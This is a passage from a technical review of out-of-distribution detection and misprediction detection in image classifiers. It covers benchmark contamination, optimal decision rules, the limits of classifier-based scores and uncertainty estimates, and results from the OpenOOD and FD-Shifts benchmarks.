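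OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out these two resized datasets, but subtler differences are harder to remove. Two collections of photographs can differ in resolution, how strongly the files were compressed, how tightly the pictures frame their subject, and typical backgrounds. The collection method also matters, since a set of plant photographs from nature enthusiasts will have more greenery than pictures found by searching the web for 1,000 kinds of object. A score that responds to any of these differences can have a high AUROC-OOD even if it would miss an unfamiliar object photographed in the usual way.

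Each near group in OpenOOD includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, as a partial safeguard. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, and SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K.

### New classes from the same source

William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky designed the dataset in *ImageNet-OOD* to separate new classes from covariate shift. They took all their images from ImageNet-21K, so that the collection method would match ImageNet's, and removed every class that contained an ImageNet class or was contained in one. They also removed all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet classifies them inconsistently and, for example, does not place "cattle" under "herbivore". After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and a 6-hour final check, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

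They then compared MSP with newer scores on 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit is the largest logit. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal features, and ViM combines such features with the logits. ASH-B simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score. Average AUROC-OOD, in percent:

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of ImageNet classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
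|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, three of the newer scores beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, those gains almost vanish. In the last column, the sketches count as ID because they show familiar classes. Every figure in that column is below 50%, so all five scores tend to be higher for a photograph of an unfamiliar object than for a drawing of a familiar one, and this happens more often with the newer scores than with MSP.

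Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still called it an ostrich, with 98% confidence, and its MSP remained higher than that of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Under ViM, the original photograph scored higher than more than 99% of those images, but the zoomed version scored higher than only 62%. One picture is weak evidence, but a more systematic test used networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no ID data to recognise. Their AUROC should be 50% for any images. It was close to that for ImageNet-OOD, but the scores separated blurred photographs from normal ones and tended to be higher for noisy photographs than for normal ones, so they were responding to image quality even without training.

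Max-Logit's small remaining gain over MSP came from giving higher ranks to ImageNet photographs that the classifier got wrong. The two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, so the gain did not come from better detection of new classes. Ranking the misclassified photographs higher improves OOD detection results because those photographs are ID, but a system for catching mistakes should rank them lower.

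The networks in this comparison were trained only on ImageNet, and the result may not extend to networks trained on more data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that most feature-based scores clearly beat MSP when used with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. But they tested on NINCO, which draws on several outside sources and so may contain the kind of covariate shift that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky were trying to avoid.

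### Familiar objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO because they found that many "OOD" images contained ImageNet objects. They inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD datasets and left out the unclear cases:

| OOD dataset | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
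| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping categories. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in the images, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

Contamination can make a benchmark penalise the better classifier. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted an error. An older network wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was low, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected.

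ImageNet objects in the out-of-distribution images also limit how low a correct detector's FPR95 can be. Suppose a detector correctly accepts 95% of all images with ImageNet objects and rejects everything else. Its FPR95 on SSB-hard would be about 40%, because that is the share of images it would rightly accept. Yet Rozumnyi and colleagues report an FPR95 of 33.1% for the best detector on SSB-hard and 25.3% for the best one on Places. If the sample of 400 is representative, the best detector on Places must have rejected more than half of the images there that contain an ImageNet object, and the benchmark counts each of these rejections as a success. Some of them may be reasonable, since many of the objects are small or in the background, but a lower FPR95 on such a dataset is not necessarily an improvement.

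When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the false positive rates fell, in some cases by more than half, and the gap between detectors grew. On Species, the FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary. Their own dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they looked at every image.

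OpenOOD has dealt with part of this problem. Its CIFAR benchmarks exclude 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that overlap with the ID classes. For ImageNet, it added NINCO to the near group and does not use Places, but the other half of the near group is SSB-hard, and the far group still includes Textures.

The ID data contains errors as well. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images in the ImageNet validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two or three people checked each image, and they agreed that 655 showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a striped fish) labelled as an electric ray. These images make up about 1% of the validation set, so they hardly distort ordinary results, but as an OOD dataset they are the hardest of the 15 that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared. One classifier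 had an FPR95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

A detector can't recognise these 655 images by their source, because they went through the same collection process as the ID images. That may explain part of the gap. But people had also already mistaken these images for an ImageNet class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. So we can't tell from this result how much of the success on other datasets comes from differences in source.

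### The choice of OOD datasets can change the winner

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared four scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. No score beat another on every pair. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 12 of them, but on only 3 when they cut the training data to a tenth.

They also built two small examples with points in a plane to show why. In both, the classifier labels every ID test point correctly. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the training points but also far from the line between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from that line, so MSP assigns every OOD point higher confidence than every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%. A score based on distance to the training data reaches 100%. In the second example, the OOD points lie near the line, close to a few stray training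 points. MSP now reaches 100%, while the distance score reaches 32.5%. Neither score is better in general, since the result depends on where the OOD points lie.

In practice too, results vary widely between datasets. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, collected 200 OOD datasets, including satellite images, faces and butterflies. On 150 of these, ODIN's AUROC for one CIFAR-10 classifier ranged from about 57% to 100%. A paper that tested ODIN on four or five of them could have reported almost anything in that range. The ID dataset also matters. In OpenOOD v1.5, a version of ASH had the best near-OOD and far-OOD results of the scores applied to a standard ImageNet classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it was more than 12 points behind MSP in both groups.

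Averages can hide failures that matter to a user. With the best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study, the system accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With one pretrained convolutional network, the system accepted every black image when it used ViM or the Mahalanobis score, but rejected them all when it used MSP.

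Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and that researchers should study more specific versions of it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that scores from a classifier trained only on ID classes are unsuited to OOD detection.

### Problems that newer audits found

OpenOOD was still in use in 2026, for example in Li and colleagues' work on joint testing. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 point to problems that cleaning the images won't solve.

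A classifier may already have been trained on the classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that many current classifiers start from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard. This could inflate the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already looked for such an effect on NINCO and found that pretraining did not help noticeably more with the classes that ImageNet-21K contains, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

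Krumpl and colleagues introduce a dataset of 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, mostly food such as grains and nuts. A single industrial sorting machine photographed all of them against the same blue background. The near and far OOD images also come from this machine, so differences in camera or background can't reveal which images are OOD. This control limits the dataset to a narrow subject. They tested 22 scores and still describe the task as unsolved, even for OOD objects that look nothing like the ID classes.

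The opposite error, which makes detectors look too weak, is to label as OOD a class that the network was trained on. A researcher might do this to get a hard near-OOD set, but the class is then part of the data that defines what counts as normal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a detection score of 0.326 for such a class, well below chance, and 0.911 for the same class when it was left out of training. The paper proposes suspecting this error when a detector fails on a class that a classifier trained with the OOD labels can separate almost perfectly. This check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

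According to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, a detector that learns from OOD examples can pick up what is peculiar to its training datasets, which inflates its apparent gain. Training on more datasets reduced this inflation but may not eliminate it. The inflation was still shrinking when the benchmark had no more datasets to add, but the detector still relied on features that the other datasets did not share.

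Results on everyday photographs may also not hold for specialist images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a classifier that identifies surgical instruments. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on OOD images from another dataset. Scores based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 33.7% on that dataset, so they tended to rate the OOD images as more in-distribution than the ID ones.

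### Where does out-of-distribution begin?

Even a perfectly clean benchmark depends on a decision about what should count as OOD. This decision can be hard even for new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat would have a new class label, but it could also be an unusual example of the familiar animal class.

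Covariate shift is harder to label as OOD or not because it comes in degrees, as with the photographs that Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task meaningless, with no agreed point at which an image becomes OOD. The paper argues against limiting OOD detection to new classes, because some changes leave nothing to classify even though the list of classes is the same. It therefore counts a shift as OOD if it badly damages accuracy.

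Zhang and colleagues' "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes to the ID group, and a detector should score all of them above images of new classes. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on this test, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group. They regard this drop as a weakness of the detectors. But the classifier's accuracy on the wider ID group was only 54%, so nearly half of the images that should score high are ones it gets wrong.

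## Why can the best score for one task fail at the other?

Detecting mispredictions and detecting OOD inputs require different scores, even when every relevant probability is known exactly. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best rule for each task, derived by comparing the loss from accepting an input with the loss from rejecting it.

### The best rule for mispredictions

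Suppose that every input is ID. A wrong answer that the system accepts costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and a rejection costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. Let m(x) be the probability of the likeliest class given the input x. A classifier that always picks the likeliest class is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so accepting its answer costs 1 − m(x) on average, while rejecting it costs c. Accepting is at least as cheap when

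m(x) ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should accept answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. Changing the penalties moves the threshold but does not change the order of the inputs, so m(x) is the best score for this classifier whatever the penalties are.

Real classifiers sometimes pick a class that isn't the most likely one. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that what matters for a fixed classifier is the expected loss of the prediction it actually makes. If all mistakes count equally, this is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

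Chow's rule depends only on the class probabilities at x, not on how common inputs like x are. Labelled training data are enough to estimate those probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's estimate of m(x).

### The best rule for OOD inputs

Now suppose that a share π of the inputs is ID and the rest come from another source. Let p_in(x) be the ID density, which measures how thickly ID inputs cluster around x, and p_out(x) the OOD density. The possible errors are rejecting an ID input and accepting an OOD one, and each costs 1. Rejecting everything near x loses ID inputs in proportion to π × p_in(x). Accepting everything near x lets in OOD inputs in proportion to (1 − π) × p_out(x). So the system should accept x when

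p_in(x) / p_out(x) > (1 − π) / π

Here too, the costs and the value of π affect only the threshold. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more OOD inputs than the density ratio at the same false-alarm rate. The density ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC-OOD.

This rule uses neither the class labels nor the classifier. Training data can help estimate p_in, but p_out describes inputs that the detector's builder usually hasn't seen, so the builder has to guess p_out, explicitly or implicitly. For example, scoring inputs by p_in alone amounts to guessing that p_out is the same everywhere.

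Even that guess depends on how the inputs are measured. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues note that a change of coordinates changes p_in but not the ratio. If someone records the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness, both densities are multiplied by the same factor at each point, so the ratio stays the same. But the factor differs from point to point, so ranking the inputs by p_in can give a different order.

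### Two familiar classes and a new one

Suppose each input is a single number x, and there are two equally common ID classes whose values follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and variance 1. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x and is right 84% of the time. Here m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)). The OOD inputs come from a new class, also normal, with mean 6 and variance 1.

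| x | ID density | Largest class probability, m(x) | ID density / OOD density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 50% | 40 million |
| 1 | 0.226 | 88% | 150,000 |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | over 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| −6 | 0.0000007 | over 99.99% | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

The ID density is highest at x = 0, but the prediction there is right only half the time. At x = 1 the density is slightly lower and the prediction is right 88% of the time. At x = 6 the ID density is below 10⁻⁶, but the classifier's confidence is close to 100% because nearly all of the rare ID inputs there belong to the class centred at +1.

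The last row shows why a low ID density isn't enough to call an input OOD. An input at −6 is as rare among ID inputs as one at 6. But the new class is far less likely than the ID distribution to produce an input at −6, so the density-ratio rule accepts it.

If a mistake is five times as bad as a rejection, Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.69 and 0.69 and accepts almost the whole new class. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the density-ratio rule rejects everything above 3.36 and accepts all the inputs that are about equally likely to belong to either known class, so the two rules never reject the same input.

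In this example, the ID density falls steadily with distance from 0 while m(x) rises, so the two scores order the inputs in exactly opposite ways:

| Score | AUROC-f | AUROC-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.80 | 0.0002 |
| ID density | 0.20 | 0.9998 |
| ID density / OOD density | 0.50 | 0.9999 |

The classes overlap too much here for any score to have an AUROC-f above 0.80. The best possible OOD score ranks right predictions above wrong ones no better than chance, because it falls steadily from left to right, while the predictions most likely to be wrong are in the middle.

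If the new class moves from 6 to 0, the classifier and training data stay the same, but the density ratio is now lowest at 0 and rises in both directions, as m(x) does. The largest class probability therefore becomes the best possible OOD score, with an AUROC-OOD of 0.64, while the AUROC-OOD of the ID density falls to 0.36. If the two familiar classes are also further apart, at −4 and +4, few ID inputs lie between them, and the largest class probability reaches an AUROC-OOD of 0.995.

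Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a similar drawing of two normal classes, in which OOD inputs lie both between the classes and beyond them on either side. Chow's rule rejects the region between the classes, so it also catches the OOD inputs there. They use this to explain why MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks. MSP misses the OOD inputs on the outer sides because it is high there. A score that follows the density ratio can detect those inputs, but it need not rank mispredictions well, and they found that many OOD methods rank them worse than MSP does.

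Paplhám and colleagues built a richer example, a regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. The best rule for avoiding errors rejected the noisy region, and the best rule for OOD detection rejected the region with little training data.

They also ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image. They used these labels to measure regret, the part of a classifier's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. The ranking by how well the methods identified regret was almost the same as the selective prediction ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Its correlation with the OOD rankings was only 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. Because the selective prediction ranking is so close to the regret ranking, it can't closely match the OOD rankings either.

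### Unsure of the label, or unfamiliar with the input?

In practice, nobody has the exact probabilities. Most OOD scores come from a network that learned only to tell the ID classes apart, and Li and colleagues argue that such a network is unsuited to OOD detection. A logit-based score measures how unsure the network is about which ID label to assign, and a feature-based score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. They argue that neither score measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and that no minor change to the scores will fix this.

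The logit-based score that works best for one task can fail at the other because label uncertainty, which is about which known class an input belongs to, differs from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training source. An input can have a lot of one kind of uncertainty and none of the other.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes. Such a photograph is ID, but more than one label fits it, so low confidence in any single label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the collection of new classes from ImageNet's own source, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

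*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that wrong labels in the training data can produce a similar overlap. The classifier may look accurate on clean test labels but still make a group of low-confidence mistakes on ID inputs, with scores that overlap those of OOD inputs. A threshold set to reject OOD inputs also rejects many of these mistakes. Those rejections count as errors in OOD detection, although a user would probably welcome them.

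The opposite confusion occurs when a classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold can separate those dogs from the trucks.

Large networks also make many confident predictions on OOD images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, a system using MSP that accepted 95% of the ID images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. On ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 77% of the images with a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 56% with the largest model, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

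Some of their other evidence is less convincing. Every logit-based score performed at about chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, an ImageNet class, among those images, so some of the network's confidence may be justified. For text, they used a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the system accepted about 95% of the pairs, as a random score would. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting a pair is harmful only if the network gets it wrong.

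### Dogs that look like cats to the network

Feature-based scores could in principle detect an unfamiliar input that the network labels with confidence, but they depend on which features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks using only animal-like features, so it doesn't need to learn how a cat differs from a dog.

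When they used dogs as the OOD class, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A person would have no trouble telling these dogs from cats, so the task itself isn't impossible. (The overlap appears in a plot of only two dimensions of the features, however, and others might separate the animals better.)

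To find out how much of the information is missing, they ran what they call an oracle experiment on four ImageNet classifiers:

1. They collected the features of ID images and of images from one OOD dataset.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier, the oracle, to tell the two groups apart. Unlike a normal detector, it had labelled examples of both.
3. They tested the oracle on new images from the same two groups and compared its AUROC with that of the Mahalanobis score.

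Even the oracle could not fully separate the groups on the harder OOD datasets. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a score that allows a curved boundary could separate the groups better. However, the oracle may have learned to recognise how each dataset was collected, which would make new classes look easier to detect than they are.

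The gap between the oracle and the Mahalanobis score is more informative. A further test kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, with the number chosen by looking at the results. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features therefore already contained much of the useful information, but the ordinary score also included directions that didn't help and obscured it.

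A detector can't just use the helpful directions, because which ones help depends on the OOD data. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. This is the problem with p_out in practice, since the best score depends on the unfamiliar inputs and can't be determined from the ID data alone.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* independently found a similar gap in 19 clean settings across seven datasets. Using measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels could distinguish ID from OOD data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. In one of the hardest cases, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier with labels reached 0.88, while the other detectors stayed between 0.51 and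 0.60. These results support the argument about not knowing where to look more than the idea that the information is usually missing altogether.

### Why classifier scores often work anyway

MSP often does well at OOD detection, although it should do no better than chance if the objection were a complete account. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that its AUROC on common benchmarks ranges from 75% to 99%, and they give two reasons why it does well.

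One reason is that a deep network learns during training to respond to patterns that distinguish its classes, such as wheels or fur. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns or combines them in odd ways. A class's logit is large when the network's final features are strong and match the pattern for that class. Weak or oddly mixed features therefore tend to give logits that are closer together, which lowers the top probability.

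Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering on handwritten digits reduced to 9 × 9 black and white pixels. They fed a network about 134 million (2²⁷) random patterns and looked at the ones it classified most confidently. These were noisy, but all had features resembling digits.

The other reason is how the network arranges its classes. Training tends to spread them evenly in feature space, which leaves a large uncertain region in the middle where weak or odd features end up. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the final layer of a network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three digit classes. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only the even arrangement and the learned one were good at detecting pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution.

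This is like placing the new class at 0 instead of 6 in the example with two normal classes. The unfamiliar inputs then fall where the label is uncertain, so label uncertainty becomes a good stand-in for OOD uncertainty. But this works only for inputs that the filter weakens. A dog shown to a network trained on cats has most of the features that the network detects, so the filter does little to weaken it.

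Pearce and colleagues also found signs of the overlap that Li and colleagues later described. They trained networks on one of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. A score based on how evenly the softmax spreads its probability had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and an estimate of the density of the final features had 92.6%. They attributed the 7.4 points still missing from 100% to familiar and unfamiliar images having the same features, though a better density estimate might have recovered some of them. With pretrained networks, the density score's AUROC was close to 100%, but those tests compared subjects such as satellite images, pets and flowers, which are far easier to tell apart than cats and dogs.

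The dispute is therefore partly about which inputs the system will receive. A classifier score can be useful without estimating the density ratio if the OOD inputs happen to give weak or unusual features. Li and colleagues show that this condition often fails, especially for near OOD, and good average performance on a few distant datasets can't rule out such failures.

### Combining scores or enlarging the network

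Combining the two families of scores might catch some inputs that one family misses. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. The sum helped some models on Textures, but had no clear advantage over one of the scores alone on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. Combining the scores can't help with an input whose features match those of an ID class, because the logits are computed from those same features.

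Larger networks and more training data help more. A network trained on a wider range of images is likely to learn features that also separate classes outside its label set. But the improvement on ImageNet-OOD was slow, and even with ViT-G/14 the oracle fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC.

Some of the improvement may also come from pretraining on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. This adds to Krumpl and colleagues' concern about such benchmarks.

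Across the same models, more accurate classifiers were generally better at OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that this doesn't always hold when the architecture stays fixed. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, and averages the results of 21 detection methods. As accuracy rose, OOD detection first improved and then got worse. Some training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compressed the features and made ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

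*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a second network, the teacher, to guide a classifier's training and try to make it learn more than it needs to tell its classes apart. For classifiers limited to a single subject area, this cut the Mahalanobis score's false positive rate on images from other areas from 25.6% to 13.9%. The teacher alone had a rate of only 1.1% on those images, but 81.2% on new classes from the same area. Guided training also helped with these new classes, though the paper still calls the problem "largely unsolved".

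### Measuring what the network doesn't know

Many researchers hoped to solve the problem by separating two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photograph could show either a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little knowledge to choose between possible models. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. Networks that agree about familiar images might well disagree about strange ones.

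Li and colleagues object that the disagreement disappears with enough ID data. As the training set grows without limit, the data determine the network's parameters, so the epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input and can no longer be used to identify unfamiliar ones. In an experiment with three classes (aeroplane, dog and truck), they estimated the uncertainty in a network's last layer. OOD detection got worse as they added training data, and approached the result for a single network with no such estimate.

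That is a strong argument against defining OOD by this measure, but a weaker one against using it, because real training sets are finite. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much the possible models disagree, was the best at OOD detection. According to the paper, this result may depend on the kind of shift, and the best measure for OOD detection isn't necessarily the best for selective prediction.

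*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the premise that more data always removes epistemic uncertainty. It constructs a case in which no amount of data from the training source helps, but a single sample from elsewhere removes the uncertainty. On this view, the measure that vanishes in Li and colleagues' argument captures only part of what a model may not know. A better measure could still exist, but the missing knowledge would have to come from outside the training source.

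### Modelling the training data

A generative model estimates p_in(x) from the ID data, without class labels. This avoids the narrow features a classifier learns but still does not account for p_out.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a more accurate model of the ID data is a worse OOD detector. The ID inputs are normal with mean 0, the OOD inputs are normal with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model that matches the ID data exactly has an AUROC-OOD of 0.86. If the model's centre is moved far to the left, it fits the ID data very poorly, but its AUROC-OOD rises to 0.92. This is because it now gives lower scores to inputs further to the right, which is the best possible way to rank these inputs.

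With ImageNet features, deliberately making a density model fit the in-distribution data less well also steadily raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. A large image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

The level of detail at which a model learns frequencies also matters. Suppose the ID data consist of equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will treat any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. This is correct for individual breeds but useless for detecting animals other than dogs and cats, so the user has to decide which differences count.

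### Bringing in examples of the unfamiliar

The remaining remedies use some information about p_out. In outlier exposure, the network trains on both ID images and a set of outliers, and learns to spread its probability evenly over the ID classes for the outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 and found that it improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

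Outlier exposure also reduced the network's accuracy on changed images of the familiar classes by more than 10%. It had trained the network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, including some that the network could otherwise have classified correctly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a shift or report it. When images come from a new hospital's scanner, continuing to classify them correctly may be better than rejecting them all.

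Another option is to add a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They consider this the most natural way to fix the mismatch, as long as the examples represent what the system will meet later. That condition is hard to meet in autonomous driving, for instance, where each surprise may be different from the last. *AP-OOD* (2026) also says that such examples are hard to find in practice, and presents large, varied outlier sets as a substitute.

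Vision-language models match images to text, so the examples can be words. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that adding a vocabulary for things outside the ImageNet classes beat the best logit-based score by 1.4 to 8.7 points for six of eight such models. They think the size and choice of the vocabulary are crucial.

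## Do methods designed for out-of-distribution detection also catch ordinary mistakes?

In most papers that propose an OOD detector and train it alongside a classifier, the stated goal is to catch the classifier's errors. But the reported results measure how well the detector separates datasets, so readers can't tell whether it also catches errors on in-distribution images. A few large studies have tested the same methods on both tasks. Scores designed for OOD detection usually separate ordinary mistakes from correct predictions less well than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does, sometimes much less well. Some training methods improve both results, but none is the best on both.

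### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts in response to three faults they saw in existing tests. One was the split between research communities described earlier. The tests also covered few of the things that go wrong in practice. Work on mispredictions rarely left the training source, and work on OOD detection looked only at new classes. Other researchers had built many datasets of covariate shifts to see whether classifiers stay accurate, but hardly anyone had used them to see whether a confidence score catches the resulting errors. The third fault was the mismatch between what OOD papers promise and what they measure. (Jaeger and colleagues accept the dataset label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to fail.)

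They trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers of SVHN, the tissue images of CAMELYON-17, the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, and BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet photographs into broad classes. Depending on the dataset, each score then faced some of these test images:

- ordinary ID images
- familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a breed missing from the training set or tissue from another hospital
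- images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths
- new classes, both near and far

The study compared 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and averaged most results over five training runs. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

For the new-class tests, they removed every ID image that the classifier got wrong, so that a score could not gain by ranking these mistakes above the OOD images. If the mistakes were counted as failures instead, the tests would measure more than the detection of new classes. In the ten-image example from the first section, score A put six of 24 pairs in the wrong order. Four of these involved an ID mistake that ranked below an OOD image, which is harmless. Without the two ID mistakes, 14 of the remaining 16 pairs are in order, and score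 A's AUROC-OOD rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

Excluding in-distribution mistakes from the evaluation can change which method looks best. On iWildCam with the vision transformer, a version of Max-Logit averaged over dropout runs had the best AUROC of the nine scores under the standard protocol, but came eighth once those mistakes were excluded. On SVHN, where the classifier makes few mistakes, the rankings hardly changed.

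The results for MSP and the Mahalanobis score on the vision transformer show how much depends on the test. AURC, multiplied by 1,000:

| Training data | Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ID | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID and CIFAR-10 (near) | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID and SVHN (far) | 456 | 470 |
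| SVHN | ID | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN | ID and held-out digits (near) | 147 | 124 |
| SVHN | ID and CIFAR-10 (far) | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| iWildCam | ID | 86.1 | 188 |
| iWildCam | ID and held-out classes (near) | 267 | 360 |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the new-class tests add thousands of images that the classifier can't get right. When SVHN is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, 29% of the predictions are wrong whichever score is used, and even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 47. Mahalanobis, at 48.8, is only about 2 points above that minimum, while MSP, at 52.7, is about 6 points above it.

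Across the benchmark, the Mahalanobis score ranked last of nine on five of the six ID tests but first on seven of the eleven new-class tests, so the two tasks clearly conflict for this score.

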